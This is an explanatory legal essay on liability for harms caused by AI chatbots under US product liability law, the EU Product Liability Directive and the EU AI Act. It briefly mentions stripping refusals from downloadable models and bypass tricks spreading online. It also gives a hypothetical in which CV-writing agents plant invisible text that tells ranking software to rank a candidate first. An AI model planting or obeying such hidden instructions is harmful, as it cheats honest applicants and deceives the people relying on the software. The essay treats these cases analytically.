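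OpenAI said publicly that it was reviewing the complaint and had suspended the relevant accounts, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. No court appears to have ruled on Doe's claims as of 6 December 2026. Whatever a court decides about warning people, suspending the account was a simple precaution that didn't require OpenAI to predict violence, and Doe had asked for it five months earlier.

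## Product liability: intended use, foreseeable use and misuse

Jane Doe's claim depends on what OpenAI did, or failed to do, once it knew about her former boyfriend. A product liability claim depends mainly on whether the product was safe enough for the uses its maker should have expected. This makes evidence of the company's care less important and the way people used the product more important, so companies often argue that the injured person misused it.

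### Four kinds of use

Suppose a company sells a meal-planning app. The instructions describe it as a source of dinner ideas for healthy adults, and the terms forbid using it for medical diets.

| Kind of use | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Intended use | A user asks for five dinners without nuts |
| Foreseeable use | A user asks whether rice left out overnight is safe to eat |
| Foreseeable misuse | A user asks for a week's menu for a relative with kidney disease |
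| Unforeseeable misuse | A user connects the app to a pump and lets its recipe quantities set the chlorine level in a swimming pool |

The instructions do not mention leftover rice, but people will obviously ask a cooking assistant about food. Requesting a kidney menu breaks the terms, but a reasonable developer would still expect somebody to do it. Only the pool owner did something the developer had no reason to plan for.

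A company can turn a foreseeable use into a misuse by forbidding it, but the use remains foreseeable, and the ban may even prove that the company expected it. Foreseeability can also change while the terms stay the same. For example, if videos of the pool trick became popular, the developer would have to start taking swimming pools into account.

### Defects in American law

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Many state courts follow, at least in part, section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which recognises three kinds of defect:

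- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. The maker is liable even if it took all possible care.
- A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's "foreseeable risks of harm" and the product is not reasonably safe without it.
- Instructions or warnings are defective if reasonable ones would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

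Courts probably won't treat a chatbot's dangerous answer like the cracked bottle, because the same software produces both good and bad answers. The risk of an occasional bad answer comes with the design, so the claimant has to propose a better one. A claimant might still make the comparison, because nearly all the other answers are fine and the developer never wanted this one. If courts accepted it, developers would be liable for every harmful error, however careful they had been.

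That makes a design claim much like a negligence claim. Like Walters and Joshi, the claimant must identify something the company should have done differently, such as checking answers about chemicals against a list of dangerous mixtures. If the company could reasonably have added that check, it usually cannot rely on a warning instead.

California, where most of the suits against OpenAI are pending, has law more favorable to claimants. In *Barker v Lull Engineering* (1978), an inexperienced operator was lifting lumber with a loader on sloping ground when the loader began to tip. He jumped off, and falling lumber hit him. The trial judge told the jury to decide whether the loader was unreasonably dangerous for its intended use, and the jury found for the manufacturer. The California Supreme Court overturned the verdict. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than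 ordinary consumers expect when they use it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. A claimant can also win by showing that the design caused the injury, unless the manufacturer proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

### Misuse and alteration

Makers do not have to guard against every abuse of a product, but courts have expected them to anticipate some odd behaviour. In *Moran v Fabergé* (1975), a teenager poured cologne over a lit candle to scent it. The cologne caught fire and burned her friend Nancy Moran, who was nearby. Maryland's highest court held that Fabergé could be liable without having foreseen that particular use. A jury could find that it was foreseeable that people would bring cologne close to a flame, and that the bottle should have carried a warning. As in *Hughes*, the injured person won because the court described the accident broadly.

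Misuse can defeat a claim by showing that the product was safe in every foreseeable use, and so had no defect, or that the defect did not cause the injury. Otherwise it usually just reduces the damages, and only if the injured person was careless. Moran had done nothing wrong, so her friend's misuse did not count against her.

Claimants have a harder case when someone has altered the product. In *Robinson v Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine to make a particular product, and a young worker was injured when his hand went through the hole. New York's highest court held that the machine's maker was not liable for the design, despite evidence that it knew what the employer had done. The same court softened this position in *Liriano v Hobart* (1998), where a supermarket had removed the guard from a meat grinder and a 17-year-old employee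 lost his hand. It held that a maker may have to warn people about such an alteration if it can foresee it.

The developer of a model that anyone can download is in a similar position. Users can retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and many do. Under *Robinson*, the developer could argue that the user had disabled a safeguard, much like cutting a hole in the gate. Under *Liriano*, it might still have to warn businesses that a retrained copy has lost its safeguards. A warning would help a deployer that downloaded the copy without knowing this, but it would not stop someone who wants the refusals removed.

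### Whether a chatbot is a product

All of this assumes that an AI system is a product. American product liability law developed around tangible things, and the leading ruling on chatbots, *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), only partly settles whether AI systems count as products.

Sewell Setzer, a boy in Florida, had recently turned 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app in which people talk to invented characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker and Google. The app's maker argued that its chatbot was software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

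In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the case go ahead. She held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Setzer's harmful conversations could still form part of the case because, on Garcia's account, he could not have had them without the design defects.

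This distinction is easy to apply in clear cases, such as a missing age check, which is a defect in the app, or a character's political opinions, which are ideas within it. But Garcia also complained that the chatbot presented itself as a real person. That complaint is harder to classify, because the sentence "I am a real person" is an expression, while letting a system tell that to children is a design choice. A good lawyer can describe almost any harmful output as the result of a design choice, so the distinction may exclude very few claims. A court that wanted it to exclude more could ask whether the company could have fixed the problem without deciding which ideas users may encounter. Garcia's complaint would pass that test, because a chatbot that admits to being software can still discuss any topic.

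Conway applied Florida law on a motion to dismiss, and her ruling binds no other court. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeal court will review it. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that early victories like this may give claimants false hope. It also raises the possibility that such suits could extinguish the AI industry. Both conclusions seem premature after one early ruling.

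### *Raine* and the terms of use

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) includes claims for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence.

In its formal answer, filed that November, OpenAI blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT and also called his use unauthorised, unintended, unforeseeable or improper, Futurism reported. Lawler's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations* lists the terms OpenAI relied on. Teenagers may not use ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and no one may use it for suicide or self-harm or bypass its protective measures. The company also relies on Section 230.

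Defendants normally list every available defence at this stage because they may lose any they leave out, so the list does not show which arguments OpenAI will press at trial. Most of the words in it do not describe a complete defence, because use can be unauthorised, unintended and improper and still be foreseeable. California's standard jury instructions require a defendant that relies on misuse to prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary" that the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that the misuse should count as the only cause of the harm.

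OpenAI will find that very hard to prove. It wrote a rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm, it points to the crisis resources that ChatGPT recommended to Adam, and it knows that teenagers ignore terms of service.

The terms may still help to reduce the damages. A California jury can consider the user's own carelessness even in a strict liability case, though it should compare a 16-year-old with other 16-year-olds, and a person in that much distress is less able to look after himself. The rule about protective measures is probably the most useful to OpenAI, because no safeguard works every time against a user determined to deceive it. But developers pay testers to attempt the same deceptions before release, so they should know which ones work. OpenAI may do better by disputing causation, or by arguing that the claims concern ChatGPT's output rather than its design.

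A San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 suits, including *Raine* and the one over Suzanne Adams's death, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that lawyers told the court in July that about two dozen suits over self-harm could become 50 or more. The judge was still working out how to proceed at that point. Tech Justice Law (2026), a campaigning legal organisation, announced three more suits in October. No court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence yet.

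### The new European directive

Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines software as a product, along with electricity and raw materials, so in Europe the Raines would not have had to argue about whether it is one. The directive exempts free and open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

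The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, but not all member states are ready. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, with no visible progress. Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reports that Germany has since passed its law, which applies from 9 December. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person cannot rely on the directive directly against a company, but the courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

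Most popular chatbots were on the market long before December 2026, but the European Union's new rules may still cover them. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, treat a product as newly on the market once an update or its own continued learning has substantially modified it. Replacing the model behind a chatbot may well qualify. However, unless other safety rules set the threshold, a change to the product's performance, purpose or type counts as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not foresee it in its initial risk assessment. This gives developers an odd incentive to predict their own upgrades in detail, because they could then argue that none of them was a substantial modification.

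### Foreseeable use and unexpected behaviour

Article 7 sets a single test for all defects. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, the effect of any ability it has to keep learning, and how other products that people can be expected to use with it could foreseeably affect it.

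The 1985 directive had a recital excluding misuse that was "not reasonable under the circumstances", according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *VI v KRONE* (2021). In 2022 the European Commission proposed putting "use and misuse" into the test itself, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*. The final article refers only to use, but under a recital this includes misuse that is not unreasonable, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children. Courts will probably draw the line roughly where they did before, with the kidney menu on the developer's side and the swimming pool on the other.

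Another recital limits foreseeable use, beyond intended and ordinary uses, to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". The word "lawful" makes a claim harder for anyone hurt by a user who asked a chatbot to help plan an attack. The victim could reply that Article 7 requires courts to consider all the circumstances, and that the public may expect a chatbot not to help with a killing, whether or not that counts as foreseeable use. Under Article 13, if the product is defective, the attacker's crime does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The recitals give the example of a hacker who exploits a security flaw.

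The directive requires the use to be foreseeable, but not the malfunction. According to its recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Abungu wants American judges to move towards this approach in negligence cases. European legislators have gone further than Abungu proposes, at least for the types of damage the directive covers.

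Warnings protect the manufacturer less than they protected OpenAI in *Walters*. Under the recitals, a manufacturer cannot escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects", and Article 15 prevents a contract from excluding or limiting liability towards the injured person. Terms of use might still influence what the public expects of a product, but they could not serve as a waiver.

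### Proving a defect

Under Article 9, a claimant with a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant. The defendant may have to compile documents that do not yet exist. If it fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

Article 10 contains further presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut. A court presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, and parts of the EU AI Act may count as such rules. It also presumes a defect after an "obvious malfunction" during reasonably foreseeable use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes, and a robot lawnmower that drives into a child's paddling pool is comparable. A chatbot's errors are harder to classify, because a wrong answer usually looks like a right one. Advice to mix bleach and acid should qualify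 as an obvious malfunction, since any chemist would recognize it as wrong, but advice on a disputed medical question would not.

If neither presumption applies, a claimant who faces excessive difficulty because of technical complexity needs to show only that a defect is likely, and the same rule can help with causation. Someone suing over an AI system does not have to explain how the system works internally. Finland's and Sweden's draft laws use weaker wording than the directive for the required difficulty, and Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

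### Undiscoverable defects and later updates

Article 11 lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is often called the development risk defence, and it is the closest thing in the directive to a defence of unforeseeability. The standard is demanding because the recitals define it as the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, whatever the company itself knew.

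The availability of the development risks defence depends largely on whether "the defect" is the system's tendency to make a certain kind of error or the particular wrong answer. *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case under the old rules, is a close comparison. Over 100 people had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The blood service knew that some donations carried the virus, but for part of the period it had no way of telling which ones. The High Court held that the defence was not available once the risk was known, even if no test could have found the virus in a given bag.

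A developer is in much the same position if it knows that a small share of answers will be dangerous but cannot tell which. European courts do not have to follow the English decision and might be more sympathetic to software, but they would have to stretch the word "discovered" to excuse a tendency that shows up in testing. Expense does not seem to be an excuse either, because checking tens of millions of answers for a very rare error would be slow and costly but not beyond the state of technical knowledge. The defence should still succeed if a system failed in a way that nobody had the scientific means to detect, as the cover did in *Doughty*.

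Countries can depart from this defence to some extent. A survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) lists nine countries that are keeping it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, while Finland's draft leaves it out.

Manufacturers also remain responsible for longer than they used to. They could once defend themselves by proving that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Article 11 removes that defence where the cause is software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control, and control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A cloud-based assistant therefore stays within its developer's control after launch. If a trick for evading its safeguards spreads online a year later and the developer does nothing, the assistant can become defective even though nobody has changed it.

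The developer of a foundation model is more exposed to liability here than in English negligence law. The model is a component of the deployer's application, so if a defect in the model makes the application defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either company. The model's developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the application's design or from instructions given by the application's maker. A business that has an assistant built and puts its own name on it also counts as a manufacturer.

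The directive limits the types of recoverable damage but sets no minimum sum for damage to property. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. If an AI assistant deletes someone's family photographs, they can claim the cost of restoring them, unless a free backup means there is no cost. Privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to a claim. Damage to reputation is not covered either, so the directive would not help James Keene even if he lived in the EU.

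### Whether a wrong answer is a defect or just information

The directive covers software but not information, and a chatbot is software that produces information. The recitals exclude the content of digital files, such as e-books, but treat a digital design file that controls a 3D printer as a product. They do not deal with a program that writes new text on request.

The Court of Justice's closest case to this problem is *KRONE*. An Austrian newspaper published a herbalist's advice to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, though the herbalist had meant minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a severe skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product (Court of Justice of the European Union, *An article in a printed newspaper that provides inaccurate health advice*, 2021). It reasoned that the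 advice was a service and the newspaper only its medium. Because the advice was unrelated to the newspaper's presentation or use, it was not one of the newspaper's inherent characteristics. The reader could still sue under other rules, such as those based on fault.

*Product Liability for Information products*, a commentary on the judgment, agrees with the result but not with all the reasoning. An AI developer will argue that the result should be the same for a chatbot. In both cases, the harm happens only because a person reads a false sentence and believes it. It would also be strange if the horseradish advice led to strict liability when a chatbot wrote it but not when a newspaper printed it.

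A better argument for the injured person is that the newspaper worked as a newspaper should, with legible ink and harmless paper, and the mistake was the herbalist's. When an assistant composes a dangerous answer, no outside author has made a mistake, and the software has failed at its only purpose. On this view the product is the assistant, and the answer is evidence that it is defective, much as a wrong reading is evidence that a thermometer is faulty. This makes the difference in treatment less strange, since strict liability exists to make manufacturers pay for failures in what they manufacture.

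The recitals give this view some support, since they list the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system among the digital services that count as components of a product. Traffic data are information, so the directive does not exclude something merely because it is information.

The argument is weaker when the assistant repeats someone else's text. An app that displays the herbalist's column word for word is much like a newspaper, but one that combines the column with three others and recommends two to five hours has produced its own advice. The Munich court used a similar distinction to decide whose statement an AI Overview was. Neither the Court of Justice nor any national court of last resort appears to have decided how the new directive applies to generated text.

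### Charts and mushrooms

American judges faced a similar problem in cases about charts for pilots. In *Aetna Casualty v Jeppesen* (1981), an airliner crashed on its approach to Las Vegas. The landing chart showed the approach from above and from the side in drawings of the same size, but one covered 15 miles and the other only three. Although the chart's figures were correct, a federal appeals court upheld the finding that it was a defective product, because the drawings misled the crew. In *Brocklesby v United States* (1985), that court held the same publisher liable for a chart that accurately reproduced a landing procedure the government had got wrong.

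When the mushroom case, *Winter*, reached that court in 1991, the judges had to explain why an encyclopedia differed from a chart. They called charts "highly technical tools" and compared a chart to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use one. They added that software might also be a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed to produce.

The comparison depends on how people use the information. A pilot descending through cloud follows the chart and has no time to question it, whereas the reader of a book is supposed to think about what it says. By that standard, an app that calculates a drug dose from a patient's weight is like a chart, and a chatbot's essay on the history of mushroom-picking is like a book. Answers to most practical questions fall between the two, but they are usually closer to a chart because the user wants a short answer to act on at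 once. *Brocklesby* also suggests that a developer could be liable for a chart-like answer that accurately copies a faulty source. That is harsher than the reasoning in Munich and *KRONE*, and a court that cares about free speech may not want to extend it beyond numbers and diagrams.

### The cleaning products again

The customer in Oregon asked whether two cleaning products could go in the same bucket, which is the kind of question a chart answers. If the customer had mixed them and breathed in the gas, the retailer would probably have argued that its assistant offered only ideas and expressions. A court following *Garcia* could answer that the customer's complaint is about the missing check on dangerous mixtures. The use was clearly foreseeable, since the retailer deployed the assistant to answer questions about its products.

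A European customer in the same position has a further argument from *KRONE*. The horseradish advice fell outside the old directive partly because it did not concern the use of the newspaper, whereas the assistant's advice does concern the use of the bleach. Under Article 7, a court considers a product's instructions for use, among other things, so if the retailer sells the bleach under its own brand, its assistant's answer might make the bleach itself defective. The customer could then win without the court having to decide whether a chatbot's answer is information.

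The Belgian cleaner cannot use that argument, because the bottles came from somewhere else. The retailer's assistant is also an unlikely basis for a claim under the directive, because an Oregon shop that serves only local customers has not supplied the assistant on the EU market. The website that reprinted the tip is in nearly the same position as the Austrian newspaper.

The cleaner's best claim is against the maker of the agent that wrote the day's instructions. The maker supplied the agent for planning cleaning jobs, and the cleaning firm used it for that. An agent that plans cleaning jobs should produce instructions that a cleaner can follow safely, and this one didn't, so the failure looks like a defect in the software, although the maker would say that the agent merely passed on information from a web page. The court might even presume a defect if it considers the malfunction obvious.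 Neither the bad web page nor the cleaning firm's failure to check the instructions reduces the maker's liability. The damages might be lower if the cleaner ignored a clear warning on the bottle.

All of this assumes that the agent went on the market on or after 9 December 2026 and that Belgium, which had only a draft law in the summer, has its rules in place. The firm cannot claim for its lost client, because only natural persons can.

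### The United Kingdom

The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old European directive and still applies in Great Britain, defines a product as "any goods or electricity". In *St Albans City Council v International Computers* (1996), a case about faulty software, an appeal judge thought that a disk containing a program was goods but that the program alone was not. A cloud-based assistant is not supplied on a disk, so a British claimant probably has no claim under the Act for harm it causes. The claim is stronger if the software runs a physical product, such as a car. English courts may take *KRONE* into account but do not have to follow it, because the Court of Justice decided it after the Brexit transition ended.

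Northern Ireland has to implement the new directive by the same deadline as the member states, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. If it meets that deadline, a cleaner in Belfast who follows a newly marketed agent's instructions and breathes in chlorine will be able to claim from the agent's maker without proving carelessness. A cleaner in Liverpool with the same injury, employer and agent would have to sue in negligence or rely on the employer's duty to provide a safe system of work.

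## The EU AI Act: foreseeable misuse and claims for damages

The EU's AI Act requires some companies to plan for foreseeable misuse, but it gives injured people no general right to damages. Public authorities enforce the Act and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches. None of that money goes to victims. An injured person can complain to the authorities but has to claim compensation under another law. A breach of the Act may help that claim, though courts have yet to decide how much.

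### Intended purpose and misuse

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. An advertisement can therefore widen the purpose beyond the uses described in the manual. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is any use outside that purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including AI systems.

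The word "misuse" does not imply that anyone is to blame. The definition also does not exclude crimes, whereas the recital on foreseeable use in the new Product Liability Directive refers only to lawful behaviour.

If a company sells software that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, a reasonable provider would expect some manager to misuse it to decide which existing staff to dismiss. Applicants might also use AI agents to write their CVs, and the agents might learn that adding a line of invisible text telling the software to rank a candidate first often works. Even if the applicants don't know about the text, the software is doing something other than its intended job because of how it interacts with other AI systems, so the provider cannot object that it expected only human applicants.

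The definition covers use of a system, and it is not obvious that copying an output counts as use. In the cleaning example, the Belgian firm's agent never used the Oregon retailer's assistant and only read a reprint of its answer. If the agent had asked the assistant directly, one AI system would have been using another.

### What providers and deployers must do about misuse

Most of the duties that rely on these definitions apply only to "high-risk" systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software for sorting CVs, scoring exams or assessing credit, and AI safety components in transport or robot-assisted surgery, but not a shop's chatbot.

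The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The European Commission's *Article 9* page sets out four steps:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of the intended use.
2. Evaluate the risks of both the intended use and foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate any other risks that appear in data collected after the system goes on sale.
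4. Adopt measures against the risks identified in the first step.

Article 9 is better read as requiring providers to reduce the risks of misuse they identify. The fourth step, taken literally, does not require this, but a later paragraph requires providers to reduce the risks "identified and evaluated" under all these steps, as far as is technically feasible. There is also little point in making a company evaluate a danger it may then ignore. The article covers only risks that better design or information could reasonably reduce, and the provider must judge any remaining risk to be acceptable.

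For the ranking software, this would mean testing whether hidden text changes the results and removing such text before the software reads a CV. The provider would also have to warn its customers about the danger of using the rankings for dismissals. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must describe any known or foreseeable circumstance, including misuse, that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

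These documents could be important evidence in a later lawsuit because the company has to write down what it foresaw, which claimants usually struggle to show. A provider that listed hidden text as a risk can't later call it unforeseeable, and one that left it out will have to explain why its assessment missed a well-known trick.

Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months where they control them. The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that deployers must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed.

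### A model sold for almost any use

All this assumes the provider had a particular use in mind. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) observes that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to identify. If a company advertises an assistant for "any task", ranking job applicants, for example, is part of its intended purpose, and hardly anything a customer does with it is misuse.

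The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) largely accept that conclusion. If a provider presents its system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The whole system then counts as high-risk. Excluding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing encourage them.

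This is sensible as a rule against empty disclaimers, but it fits poorly with Article 3 of the Act, which defines the intended purpose by what the provider specifies and treats foreseeable uses outside it as misuse. If a use can become intended because it was foreseeable, the two definitions start to overlap. The Commission has a strong case when a company sells an assistant for everything, but a weaker one when a company clearly forbids hiring decisions and its customers make them anyway. The guidelines are a draft and will not bind courts even when final.

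A customer can also change an AI system's purpose. Suppose a small recruitment agency takes a general assistant not classified as high-risk and sets it up to rank CVs. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the provider's duties, and the original company stops being the provider of that system. The original company must normally help the agency by handing over documentation, describing known failures and giving access for testing. It doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

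The agency could therefore end up responsible for assessing a model it cannot inspect. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes dividing duties along the supply chain partly by control and foreseeability. The agency's case shows why both are needed, since the agency knows exactly how it will use the assistant but the developer has far more control over how the model works.

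The Act's separate rules for the models underneath such systems do not depend on an intended purpose. They use the term "systemic risk", which covers actual or reasonably foreseeable serious effects of the most capable models on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. These effects must be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build. Developers of models with systemic risk have to evaluate them, report incidents and protect them against attack, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A single injury, such as one cleaner breathing chlorine, is not a systemic risk, but a flaw that makes thousands of assistants give the same dangerous advice might be.

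Someone who retrains a model can become its new provider, but the test is based on computing power and has little to do with danger. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes the Commission's threshold as one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Removing a model's refusals usually takes a tiny fraction of that. A person who removes the safeguards and republishes the model would therefore not normally take on the developer's duties, although this is one of the most foreseeable ways a modified model could hurt people.

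### Which duties apply now

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the duties described above. The new timetable follows.

| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules outside the high-risk regime, and enforcement against model developers |
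| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

So Articles 9, 13, 25 and 26 do not yet bind anyone, partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date, the bodies writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

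Even after December 2027, a hiring tool that was already on the market will generally stay outside these duties until its design changes significantly. This gives the provider an incentive to leave the tool unchanged, even if it needs a large safety improvement.

The Act's newest ban applies from 2 December 2026, a year before the first high-risk duties, and makes foreseeable misuse directly relevant to whether a provider has broken the law. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider also breaks it if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, including well-known ways to bypass them, and the provider must correct misuse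 that people report.

That is very close to a negligence test, except that an authority can apply it before anyone is harmed. The condition about technical modification also draws a line that American courts found difficult to draw in *Robinson* and *Liriano*. A provider must plan for the user who rewords a forbidden request, but not for one who substantially rebuilds the model. The European Parliament and Council left remedies for a neighbour depicted in a deepfake to national law.

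### Claims under national law

German law is one example of how a breach of the Act might lead to damages. Under section 823(1) of the Civil Code, a person who carelessly harms someone's life, body, health, freedom, property or similar rights must pay damages, but not for purely financial loss. Under section 823(2), anyone who culpably breaks a law intended to protect other people must compensate them, which can include purely financial loss if the law was meant to protect against it.

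A claimant under section 823(2) has to prove less foreseeability than one suing in negligence in England or America. The defendant must have been at fault in breaking the protective law, but generally need not have foreseen the injury. A provider that carelessly skipped its misuse assessment could not avoid liability by showing that the particular accident was hard to predict. The court would ask whether the rule exists to prevent that kind of harm to that kind of person, much as an American court would under the risk standard.

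It is hard to decide whether the AI Act is a protective law in this sense. A rule qualifies only if protecting individuals is one of its purposes, rather than a side effect, and if a private claim fits the wider system of liability. No court appears to have decided the point for the AI Act, and the answer will probably differ from article to article. For example, the ban on non-consensual intimate images plainly protects the person in the picture, while a duty to register a system in a public database mainly helps the authorities.

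It is unclear whether a breach of Article 9 can support a claim for damages. The article covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, which favours allowing such claims. But a company could reply that the Act relies on regulators and fines, and that the EU considered a separate law on damages and then abandoned it.

The diesel scandal makes that reply less convincing. In *QB v Mercedes-Benz Group* (2023), a buyer complained that the software in a used car reduced exhaust cleaning in cold weather. The EU's vehicle approval rules provided for penalties and did not mention buyers' claims, but the Court of Justice held that they protected individual buyers as well as the public, and that member states must let buyers claim compensation. Germany's highest civil court, which had earlier refused to read the rules this way, then allowed buyers 5% to 15% of the purchase price, even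 where the manufacturer had only been negligent.

But the Court of Justice relied partly on the certificate a carmaker supplies with each vehicle to assure the buyer that it meets the rules. A rejected job applicant gets no such assurance from the maker of the ranking software. The applicant would have to persuade the court that the hiring rules exist to protect people in their position, which seems right, and that those rules protect wages as well as fundamental rights, which is much less clear.

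The test is simpler in France and Belgium. In France, breaking a statutory duty is ordinarily a fault, and a claimant can recover lost money without first identifying a protective law. Belgium's civil code also treats the breach of a specific legal rule as fault. That does not help the Belgian cleaner much, because an agent that plans cleaning jobs is probably not high-risk unless it assigns tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits. If no specific rule was broken, the cleaner would have to argue that the agent's maker failed to take ordinary care.

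### A breach as evidence of a defect

The new Product Liability Directive offers a second route to damages, because under it courts presume a product is defective if it breaks safety rules meant to prevent the damage. For example, a provider might test software that helps hospital staff decide which emergency patients to see first only on adults, and never consider that a busy nurse might use it for a child. If the software ranks a seriously ill child too low and the child suffers harm, the missing assessment under Article 9 of the AI Act would be good grounds for presuming a defect.

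The claimant would still have to show that the defect caused the injury, though the directive has presumptions for causation too. A missing signature on a form would not support the presumption that the product is defective, because signatures do not prevent injuries. Until the postponed high-risk duties apply, the provider has not broken them, and the child's family would have to prove the defect in another way. The rejected applicant cannot claim under the directive at all, because it does not cover lost wages without an injury.

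### The directive that the EU abandoned

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove. It would have lowered the claimant's burden of proof, let courts order companies to produce evidence, and created a presumption of causation (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*). It would have covered any kind of loss that national law already recognised, including financial loss.

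An honest applicant who lost a warehouse job to candidates with hidden text in their CVs shows how it would have worked. The applicant would have to prove four things in a claim against the provider:

- The provider was at fault, for example because it never assessed this misuse.
- That fault affected the ranking.
- The ranking cost the applicant the job.
- National law protects the applicant against this kind of loss.

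The directive would have helped with the first two points. A court could have ordered the provider of a high-risk system to disclose its risk assessment, and presumed a breach of duty if the provider refused. If the applicant proved the fault and showed that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the ranking, the court would normally have presumed a causal link between the two. The provider could have rebutted both presumptions. The directive would not have helped with the last two points, and a German claim is most likely to fail on the final one.

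The European Parliament's internal market committee called the proposed directive premature and unnecessary, and asked the committee in charge to propose rejecting it, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. This came just after US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American pressure may have influenced the decision, but notes that the proposal was already in trouble.

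Kroet (2025) reports in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* that the Commission went ahead with withdrawing its AI liability proposal despite resistance from some lawmakers and member states. The withdrawal became official on 6 October 2025. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) adds that the Commission said it would consider a new proposal or another approach.

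Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the directive would have led to different rules in different member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Countries could indeed have kept rules more favourable to claimants. But without the directive there is no common minimum, so the applicant's chances depend even more on which country's law applies.

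### Lost money and damaged reputations

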